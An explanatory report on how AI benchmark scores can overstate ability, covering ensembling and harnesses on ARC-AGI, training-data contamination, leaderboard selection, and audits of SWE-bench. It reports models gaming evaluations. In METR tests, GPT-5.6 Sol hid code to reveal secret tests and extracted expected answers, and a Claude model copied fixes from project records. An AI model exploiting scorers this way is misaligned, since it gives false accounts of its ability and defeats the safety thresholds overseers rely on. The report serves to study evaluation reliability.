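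Entries to the ARC competitions used this kind of search early on. Together, past entries solved far more puzzles than the best single entry. Their combined score is a pass@k result, with different programs in place of repeated attempts, and it depends on how much the sets of puzzles they solved overlap. Ten entries that each solve 20 of 100 puzzles might together solve all 100, or only 20 if they all solve the same ones. A high combined score helps in judging how hard the benchmark is, because it shows that at least one entry can solve each puzzle counted, but it doesn't show that any single system can solve them all.

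OpenAI's o3-preview, an early version of o3, scored higher on the first ARC-AGI benchmark at the more expensive of two compute levels. A comparison with people therefore depended on which score was used and how much weight the reader gave to cost.

On ARC-AGI-2, developers built the search into systems around commercial models. *ARC Prize 2025* calls the method a refinement loop: the system proposes a solution to a puzzle, gets feedback and revises it, repeatedly. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmarks, reported that the best verified score for a commercial model on its own was 37.6%, by Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20 per puzzle. The best entry in that year's competition, which tightly limits computing, scored 24% on a separate private set at $0.20 per puzzle. Refinement systems had their own verified category, led by one built on Gemini 3 Pro.

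These composite systems later passed the average human score of 60%. Models then did the same without the loop. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On both, it received the puzzle and returned a grid, with no tools or outside program to check its work. It could reason at length before answering, so it may have tried and rejected many rules internally within a single attempt.

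A forecaster who had used the composite scores to estimate when a single model would reach human level would have been months too early. On the most favourable reading of ensembling, the composite scores were an early sign of what a single model would do.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with simple games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, each level is worth:

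level score = (human actions / model actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If the human reference is 20 actions, a model that takes 25 gets 64% for the level, and one that takes 200 gets 1%. Because extra actions lower the score so sharply, a model can't raise its score by trying everything.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published the day the model launched in September 2026, reported that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. Both runs used the semi-private set, games that ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to the developer's servers during the test.

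The harnesses differ in what information they preserve. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model records what to keep in notes to itself. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests. When the record of the game grows too long, it uses the developer's compaction, which summarises older material instead of dropping it.

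In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders examined failed games by GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the official harness deleted the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it produced to a sixth.

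Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort suggest that memory was its main difficulty too:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
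| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored higher at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. The adapter runs cost less at every setting. On the games that both harnesses solved, ARC Prize counted 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) with the adapter. Unlike with Gemini Ultra's 32 samples, OpenAI didn't get the higher score by using more computing. At an equal budget, the adapter's advantage would be at least as large.

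### What OpenAI claimed and how others responded

OpenAI wrote on its launch page that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". Its results table listed Astra at 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. According to a footnote, Astra used OpenAI's own harness, with two changed settings that better matched real use and did not specifically target the benchmark. The scores for Sol and Opus 5 came from ARC Prize's harness. TNW admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had repeated the comparison with Sol without mentioning that the harnesses differed.

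Astra still scores much higher than Sol when the two are tested with similar setups. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% and Astra 99.9%, although OpenAI measured Sol on the public games and ARC Prize measured Astra on the semi-private ones. The two sets aren't equally hard. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, but Sol scored higher on them with the official harness, at 13.3%. Astra's score was about 13 times Sol's in the launch table, but about 8 times or less with similar setups.

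With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize wrote that the model had surpassed human parity on this measure. But ARC Prize did not endorse OpenAI's claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI), writing that it was "not claiming that it is AGI" because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

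In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the critic Marcus (2026) found the model impressive and was pleased that it built explicit models of the games, which he had long argued AI needed to do. But he thought the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks. Some evidence supports his caution. Astra scored 61, the same as Sol, on the Intelligence Index, which covers a broad range of tasks and is run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis.

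Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, made a more general complaint about the launch, accusing OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", or running tests again under different conditions until the number improves. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, had found that the company kept changing published scores after the launch. One change raised the score of Sol, an older model, on a test of recent software flaws from 5.5% to 11.5%, because the new figure came from a level of reasoning effort that OpenAI doesn't sell. That change can't have been meant to flatter Astra, but it shows that a setting can easily double a score. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Fortune that such figures routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies should say what changed whenever they revise one.

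The ARC-AGI-3 score also changed, from 98.6% in the draft sent to journalists to 99.9% on the published page. These are ARC Prize's adapter results for maximum and high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the better one. It says it reports the highest score at any effort level. That policy raises every score a little, because test results are noisy. If six runs have the same true score and each varies by a standard deviation of two points, the best of them will be about 2.5 points too high on average. The choice hardly matters for Astra, since all six adapter runs scored above 96%, but it could change the winner in a contest decided by half a point, like SuperGLUE.

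### Is memory part of the model?

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a future general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down. The shared interface also lets ARC Prize compare models from different companies. OpenAI answers that people use its models in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex with both settings switched on, so a test without them doesn't measure the models as people use them.

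OpenAI has the better argument when models are compared with people. The human players could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so a harness that erases a model's reasoning after each move handicaps it in a way that has little to do with learning new games. This handicap partly caused Sol's low score. The Standard harness is still useful for comparing models with one another if it handicaps them all equally, but it is doubtful that it does. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude.

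François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rules out harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, even if they differ between companies, as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported. Astra's 99.9% is legitimate by this standard. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, whereas TNW points out that it uses documented features that any developer can call. Both can be true, since anyone can turn the features on for OpenAI's models but a rival presumably can't use them with its own models.

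An experiment with Duke University shows why Chollet objects to custom harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one ARC-AGI-3 game with a harness that people had built by hand for games they knew, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. The harness's builders had worked out the game themselves and put their understanding into the software. Two games are too few for the exact figures to mean much, but such a large drop is hard to explain if the ability belonged to the model.

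A harness built by the chip company Nvidia is harder to judge. Nvidia reported that Claude Opus 5 completed all 183 levels of the public games with a score of 100%, compared with about 30% in ARC Prize's test. The harness has a persistent memory and a supervisor, a second component that steps in when the main agent keeps repeating itself without making progress. Nvidia had developed the system to speed up software for its chips, which is some evidence that it is not just a collection of tricks for ARC-AGI-3. But Nvidia adapted the interface to the games with ideas from another harness designed for them, and anyone can study the public games. The company also says that the two scores don't measure how much its system contributed, because the effort setting and the test conditions differed too. A result on the semi-private games would resolve much of the doubt.

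ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own code. In a maze game with moving guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. This is a real skill that customers would pay for. However, the human players couldn't run code and had no scratch pad, so this setup can't show that Astra plays better than people under equal conditions.

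The choice of human baseline matters about as much as the choice of harness. At the benchmark's launch, the reference for each game was the second-best of ten first-time players, but ARC Prize's account of Astra uses the median player who finished the level. OpenAI estimated from game records that the average human tester scored 48%. If that figure carries over to the semi-private games, Astra beat the average person with either harness, while Sol did so with neither. If "human level" means 100%, the share of games that people have shown they can solve, Astra comes close only with the adapter.

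### When many attempts are the right measure

For a milestone, the right score to report is often the one from a single attempt in a plain harness. When a company says its model beats accountants, people will understand that a customer can ask once and get a better answer than an accountant's. The model in the worked example can't offer that, since it answers 59% of questions correctly in one attempt and people answer 65%. The company can fairly advertise the 72% only if its product also runs 25 attempts and returns the majority answer, because that is then the accuracy customers get.

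For a safety trigger, a developer that reports only a model's success rate on a single attempt can badly understate the danger, even if the rate is accurate. Someone who wants to break into a computer can try as often as the target's defences allow, and knows at once when an attack has worked. If the model has a 10% chance per attempt, the attacker has a 93% chance of at least one success in 25 attempts, and needs only ten attempts on average to succeed.

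ARC Evals (now METR, and unrelated to ARC Prize) built this reasoning into its guidelines for safety tests. Evaluators should give the model the best available harness, try several versions and use the one that performs best, partly because users of a widely released model will try many different approaches. The guidelines also distinguish real limits from spurious failures, which a small fix would remove, such as software that accidentally cuts off the instructions. A harness that deletes the model's reasoning after every move seems to cause a spurious failure. If a score of 80% on ARC-AGI-3 had been a safety trigger, the Standard harness would have produced a false negative for Astra. ARC Evals described its advice as informed guesses that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation, but the Astra result fits the advice well.

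Some attackers cannot tell when an attempt has succeeded. A novice who asks for help with a biological weapon may get one correct protocol among 25 and not know which it is. Testing each in a laboratory would take weeks and risk discovery. In that case, the majority vote is a better guide to the danger than pass@25, unless the attacker has an expert or another model that can judge the answers. The same benchmark score could therefore need to be treated differently in cybersecurity and biology.

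Ordinary work often requires every step to succeed, whereas pass@k requires only one success in k attempts. If an agent must complete k steps without a mistake and has probability p of getting each one right, its chance of success is pᵏ. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 25 steps without an error only about 7% of the time, though its pass@25 on any one of those steps would be practically 100%. A developer that quotes only the pass@25 figure is reporting accurately, but a business that relied on it to replace staff would find the model less reliable than it expected.

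Ensembling is gaming when a developer uses the combined score to support a claim about something else, usually how one model performs in a single attempt, and does not disclose the difference.

Combined scores also have some value as forecasts. The ARC Prize Foundation expects the best ideas from harnesses to move into the models, as happened with chain-of-thought prompting: users told models to reason step by step, and models later learned to do it unprompted. Sol needed retained reasoning and compaction to reach 38.3% in July, and by September Astra scored 62.7% without them. If a developer's current model crosses a safety threshold only with votes or a better harness, the developer should probably expect its next model to cross it without them.

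## Tuning to the test: controlled experiments and audits of published scores

A developer that needs 25 votes per question to pass a human baseline has to pay for the extra compute every time. A model that saw the questions during training may need only one attempt in a plain harness, and readers can't tell from the score that this happened. Researchers have measured the effect by deliberately training models on test material. They have also checked published scores with fresh questions and audited the benchmarks themselves.

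### Training on reworded questions

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta, on benchmark questions that a stronger language model had reworded. For the programming test, they used a related model, CodeLlama.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score before | Score after |
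|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 54.8 | 89.9 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 36.0 | 81.1 |

A small model trained on paraphrases of the MMLU test, with the original answer options kept, scored 89.9%, just above the estimated expert score of 89.8%. When Yang and colleagues reworded the options as well, the model scored 85.9%, about four points below the experts. Training raised the model's score by more than 30 points, even though the untrained model had five solved examples in its prompt and the trained one had none. A gain that large can hardly have come from better knowledge of law or medicine.

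Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for text that also appears in the test. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. Rewording the test questions defeats these searches. One GSM8K question begins with ducks that "lay 16 eggs per day", and in a paraphrase they "produce 16 eggs each day". The arithmetic and the answer are the same, but the two versions share no run of ten words.

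A search for matching ten-word sequences found none of the reworded MMLU questions, partly because each question was reworded until the text search no longer caught it. Searching by meaning, which turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are, worked better, but one version missed nearly all the questions that had been translated into Chinese. It also needs a similarity cutoff, and a cutoff that works for algebra misses copies in sociology. The most reliable method used a search by meaning to find the closest passages, then used GPT-4 to judge whether any of them was the same question.

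With this method, Yang and colleagues found that close copies also get into training data by accident. CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises written by an OpenAI model, contained rewordings of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems. The MATH benchmark's training set contained rewordings of 79 of its 5,000 test questions. Some developers now check for this. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checks 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for exact overlaps, near-duplicates and similar meaning. But outsiders can't repeat such a check unless the developer shares its training data, which the leading companies rarely do.

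The experiment shows that a model can reach an expert baseline without expert ability. It doesn't show how often this happens, because reputable developers are unlikely to train a model for 16 passes over a reworded test. It also doesn't settle how closely training data must resemble a test to count as contamination. For example, one question in GSM8K's training set differs from one in its test set only in the names and ages. Practising on the first would help a pupil answer the second, and most teachers would consider that a legitimate way to study.

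### Training on the kind of task

Developers can also train a model on the type of question in a test without showing it any copy of the test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) measured how much of the score difference between old and new models this explains. They think the practice is acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and don't regard it as malpractice.

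They tested 56 models on MMLU and GSM8K, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. Around then, developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer material to the first stage of training. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted this formula:

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N + r

C is the compute used in training, r is the score from random guessing, and c is the point at which scores start to rise above r. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. That lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

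The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, which removed nearly all of the newer models' lead. The remaining gap was no longer statistically significant.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained only some of the older models on the task and recreated a gap of about the same size. In the second, they took two benchmarks on which newer models had no apparent advantage and rewrote them as multiple-choice tests in the style of MMLU, and the advantage appeared. The content of the questions was the same, so the newer models were probably better at multiple choice in general, which memorised answers to MMLU can't explain.

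This result is compatible with real progress. The comparison holds computing constant, so larger models could still be much better than smaller ones. Equal training may also remove a real difference between models. For most customers, an older model that needs 600,000 practice problems before it can do school mathematics is worse than one that can do it immediately. The result matters more to a forecaster who sees newer models gain 19 points with the same amount of computing and expects the next generation to gain another 19. Models can benefit only once from adding practice at a type of question, and most of that benefit may already be in the scores.

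Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, extended the method to models that reason step by step. Large training sets of the right kind are hard to find for many tests, and the choice of set can change a model's score on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 by more than 16 points. Their alternative has two steps:

1. The model practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format.
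2. It then answers each benchmark question 32 times, and training rewards it for giving the most common answer. It never sees the answer key.

They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model, and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further to reason better. In the original reports, those versions scored 27 points higher than the base model on average. After both had received the same practice, the gap almost disappeared. One exception was a version that had learned from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. That version kept an advantage throughout, which shows that some training does add ability and that this method can detect it.

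The second step is a form of test-set adaptation. Wang and Heckel therefore trained several models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half, and the models scored almost as well there. The practice carried over to new questions of the same kind, which simple memorising would not do. But rewarding agreement is risky if a model starts out weak. On a set of medical cases, one small model trained without the first step learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. Its answers agreed almost perfectly, but only 25% were right.

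With both steps, MedGemma-3-4B, a small medical model, rose from 69.4% to 86% accuracy at naming the disease from a patient's full record, and two small Qwen3 models reached about the same accuracy as human doctors. A developer that had tested these models only in their original state would have reported them as below human level. If doctors' performance were a safety trigger, that result would be a false negative, and a user with a modest budget could train the model to that level. The comparison with doctors is less secure, because real diagnosis includes deciding which tests to order, and here the models had all the results from the start.

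Whether equal practice makes the comparison with people fairer depends on who the people are. The crowdworkers who set the GLUE baseline had far less practice than BERT. Doctors have practised diagnosis for years, though not in the benchmark's format.

### Picking the best of many submissions

A developer can raise a score without any training, by submitting many systems and publishing the best result. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of whether AI agents take shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, treats repeated queries of one test set as a separate route for contamination. The scores give the developer information about the test questions, even though the questions never enter the training data.

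Suppose that 100 systems each have a true accuracy of 70% and take the same 500-question test, and that their results are independent. The standard deviation of one system's score is:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 2.05 points

On average, the highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring system will therefore score about 70 + 2.5 × 2.05, or 75%, although it is no better than the rest. If the human baseline were 73%, about seven of the 100 systems would pass it by luck. The top score's lead over the average grows slowly with the number of systems. The best of ten would score about 73%, and the best of 1,000 between 76% and 77%. A test with four times as many questions would halve this lead.

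Real submissions gain less because they are rarely independent. If two unrelated systems each had 70% accuracy, one would be right and the other wrong on 42% of the questions (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). For two versions of the same model, that figure might be only 10%. The gain would then be about half as large, since it scales with the square root of that figure (√(0.10/0.42) ≈ 0.49). The best of 100 such versions would score about 72.5%, just below the imagined human baseline.

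A developer gains more by using the scores to build its next system than by just picking the system that scored best. If 100 sets of answers to 500 yes-or-no questions are all produced by tossing a coin, the best set will get about 56% right. If the developer instead reverses every answer in the sets that scored below half, then takes a majority vote of all 100 sets on each question, the combined answers will be right about 64% of the time. On new questions, the same method would get about 50% right.

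Selection of this kind exploits random error, whereas contamination biases the score in one direction. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) separates the two in a simple model where a score is the sum of a system's true quality, a systematic bias and random noise. Adding questions reduces the noise, but not the bias if the new questions have leaked too. The model is theoretical and doesn't estimate how large either error is in practice.

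### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

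P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(rating of B − rating of A))

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the site let a few large companies test many versions privately and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta had as many as 27 private variants on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good variants each had a rating with a random error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high. Meta's variants presumably also differed in quality, so their number alone doesn't show how much of Meta's rating was luck.

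The companies also received very different amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of all the site's prompts, while 83 models with openly available weights shared about 30%. The researchers tested the effect of training on such data in a controlled experiment. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

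One of these two advantages should last longer than the other. After a model's release, new votes gradually correct a rating that was merely lucky, but not one that comes from learning what Arena visitors ask and which replies they like, because the new voters have the same tastes. The site did not rule out that the public model could be a different version from the one on the leaderboard, in which case customers may get neither advantage.

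Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. They disclosed this, and also that Cohere had entered private variants to measure the effect. Chatbot Arena has no human baseline, so it has no human-level threshold to pass. But a company could withdraw its bad results in the same way from a benchmark that does have a human baseline.

### What happens on fresh questions

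Deliberate contamination raised a model's score on GSM8K by 67 points. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wanted to find out how much contamination had raised the published scores. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, they had people write 1,205 new problems of the same kind without help from AI. They kept the new set, GSM1k, private.

An audit like this is convincing only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones. The researchers matched the number of steps in each solution and the size of the answers. Then they asked 14 people to solve as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. On average, the participants solved 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Other people tried to pick the one new problem from five, and succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

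The worst-affected models scored 8% lower on the new problems than on the old ones. Nearly all versions of Mistral and Microsoft's Phi did worse on the new problems, but the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Any single score on 1,205 problems has a margin of error of about two points, so small drops mean little. Models more likely to reproduce the text of the old problems also tended to drop further, which suggests that some had partly memorised those problems.

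Even the models whose scores dropped most could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6% and still got more than half of them right. The leading models avoided a drop either because their developers were more careful or because the models were good enough not to need the leaked answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

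An 8% drop is far smaller than the 67 points in the laboratory experiment, but it is large compared with the margins in many human-level claims. A model that scores 93% on a public test with a human baseline of 90% would fall below that baseline if it lost 8 points on fresh questions. GSM1k also can't detect training on the type of question, because its new problems closely imitate the old ones and a model trained on school mathematics in this format keeps its advantage. Detecting that advantage requires the equal training that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used, or a trial on different work.

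GSM1k follows the example of a 2019 study by Benjamin Recht and colleagues, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* ImageNet is a set of photographs that systems must label. Researchers had tested their systems on the same photographs for years and published the ones that did well, so some of the published systems should have done well by luck. Recht and colleagues built new test sets in the same style for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of smaller pictures. Scores fell on the new pictures, but the ranking of the systems stayed largely the same.

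This is the main evidence against strong claims of overfitting. If the top systems had ranked high because of luck or quirks of the old photographs, their scores should have dropped the most, and the ranking should have changed substantially. A drop among good and bad systems alike could simply mean that the new photographs were harder. The result also agrees with the arithmetic for correlated submissions, since image systems tend to fail on the same pictures and picking the best of them raises the score little.

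A stable ranking of models is not enough for a human-level threshold, however, because the threshold also depends on how people do on the new questions. Suppose a model scores 92% on the old test, where people score 90%, and then 82% on the new one. It may still rank first among models. If the new test is simply harder, people might drop to 80%, and the model would still be above human level. If people score 88%, the original result was a false positive. Retesting only the models can't distinguish these cases. The ImageNet result also predates models trained on most of the public web, whose training data may include the test questions and answers.

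### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

Fresh questions expose memorised answers. They help less when a test marks correct work as wrong, because new questions marked the same way will have the same fault. They also don't stop a model from finding the answer key or tampering with the scorer, which it can do on any question. Audits of programming tests in 2026 found all three problems.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real software projects. The model gets a description of a bug and the unfixed code, and has to fix the bug. Hidden tests from the original project check whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 tasks that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected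 correct solutions. One test failed any program without a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description.

Those 138 tasks were the hard ones, so the 59.4% share of faulty tasks can't be extrapolated to the whole benchmark. It still amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If nobody could honestly pass any of them, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. People would fail the faulty tasks too, so a model scoring below 84% might be as good as any engineer. According to Esposito and Zhang, the useful information in an ageing benchmark is concentrated in its hardest questions, but many of the hardest questions in SWE-bench Verified were hard because they were broken.

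OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes. Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best score had risen by about the same amount over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses, so this doesn't prove that memory produced the improvement.

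OpenAI tested its own and other companies' models for contamination by having GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns on each task trying to elicit memorized material. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or the exact text of the task in some cases. This shows that the models had been exposed to those tasks, but not how many points each gained as a result. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older benchmark "Flawed".

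OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro less than five months after making it. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the tasks (27.4%) broken, while human engineers found 249 (34.1%).

If every broken task had been impossible, no model could have scored above 73% by the first count or 66% by the second. Faulty tests can also be too lenient, which partly explains the 80.3% score. The engineers thought the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was a test that let incomplete fixes pass. If only the other broken tasks had been impossible, the highest possible score would still have been about 75%. Models must therefore have passed some tasks that the engineers thought unfair, by guessing the hidden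 requirement, remembering it or looking it up.

There is some evidence that models look up the answers to coding tests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Hyrax (2026), a software blog, reports the coding company Cursor's finding that in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes, the model had found the fix in those records or on the web. When Cursor sealed the records and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

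If these second-hand figures are right, the 14-point fall is surprisingly small. The model had looked up fixes for about 55% of all tasks (63% of 87.1%). If it couldn't have solved any of those tasks alone, its score would have fallen to about 32%. It could apparently have solved roughly three-quarters of them without looking, so finding a copied answer doesn't prove that the model lacked the ability. To test that, an auditor has to block access to the fixes and run the test again.

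### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

An exploited scorer caused even more trouble for METR, which usually measures AI progress by estimating a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR bases task length on how long skilled people take. It uses over 100 software tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

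In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on its standard harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

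| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

For example, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that take people more than eight hours. It solves three legitimately, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the tester drops the tasks it cheated on and 80% if cheating counts as success. The model's horizon appears to be below eight hours by the first figure and above it by the other two. Because few tasks are that long, an estimate above eight hours depends on extending a curve beyond the range the tasks cover.

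All three rules have a weakness. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and the Cursor figures suggest that this is often wrong. Counting it as success gives the model credit for software it never wrote. If a model cheats mainly on tasks it finds hard, leaving those attempts out makes it look better than it is. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

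METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's critical level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

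A company that wanted to announce a milestone could have said that Sol handles tasks that take a person almost seven working weeks. A policy that required stronger safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours would have applied under the other two rules but not under METR's standard rule, although 40 hours is the top of the interval. For a safety trigger, the cautious response is to treat the threshold as possibly crossed until a new test closes the loopholes. The cheating also needs its own investigation, because the time horizon was not designed to measure a model's ability to break into the scoring system.

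## Trials of whether benchmark scores carry over to real work

A model can score high on a benchmark and still be unable to do the work the benchmark is meant to represent, even if the answer key is secret and the scoring is sound. Researchers can test this directly by having the model, or a person using it, do that work. They have run such trials in a laboratory, in software projects and in fundraising conversations, with very mixed results.

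### Beginners in a biology laboratory

By mid-2025, leading models outscored experts on several biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether these models help beginners with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet.

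The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The preregistered main endpoint was completing the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had submitted them.

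Four people with models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show whether the models helped or hurt. Two more successes in the first group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. The ratio between the two success rates has a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

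Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. However, people with models did better on four of the five tasks, including cell culture (68.8% compared with 55.3%). The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of the people with models reached 21 of them. A later, unplanned analysis pooled the tasks and estimated that having a model multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

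Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express uplift as a ratio, in which 1 means no benefit, and warn against treating "no significant difference" as a finding of safety. They recommend that researchers first choose the smallest uplift that would worry them, then check whether the whole interval lies below it. The pooled estimate passes if that threshold is five, their example, but fails if it is two, because the interval's upper end is 2.62. The trial is therefore fair evidence that mid-2025 models did not make beginners several times better at a typical task, but it neither confirms nor excludes a smaller uplift, which could still matter if many people tried.

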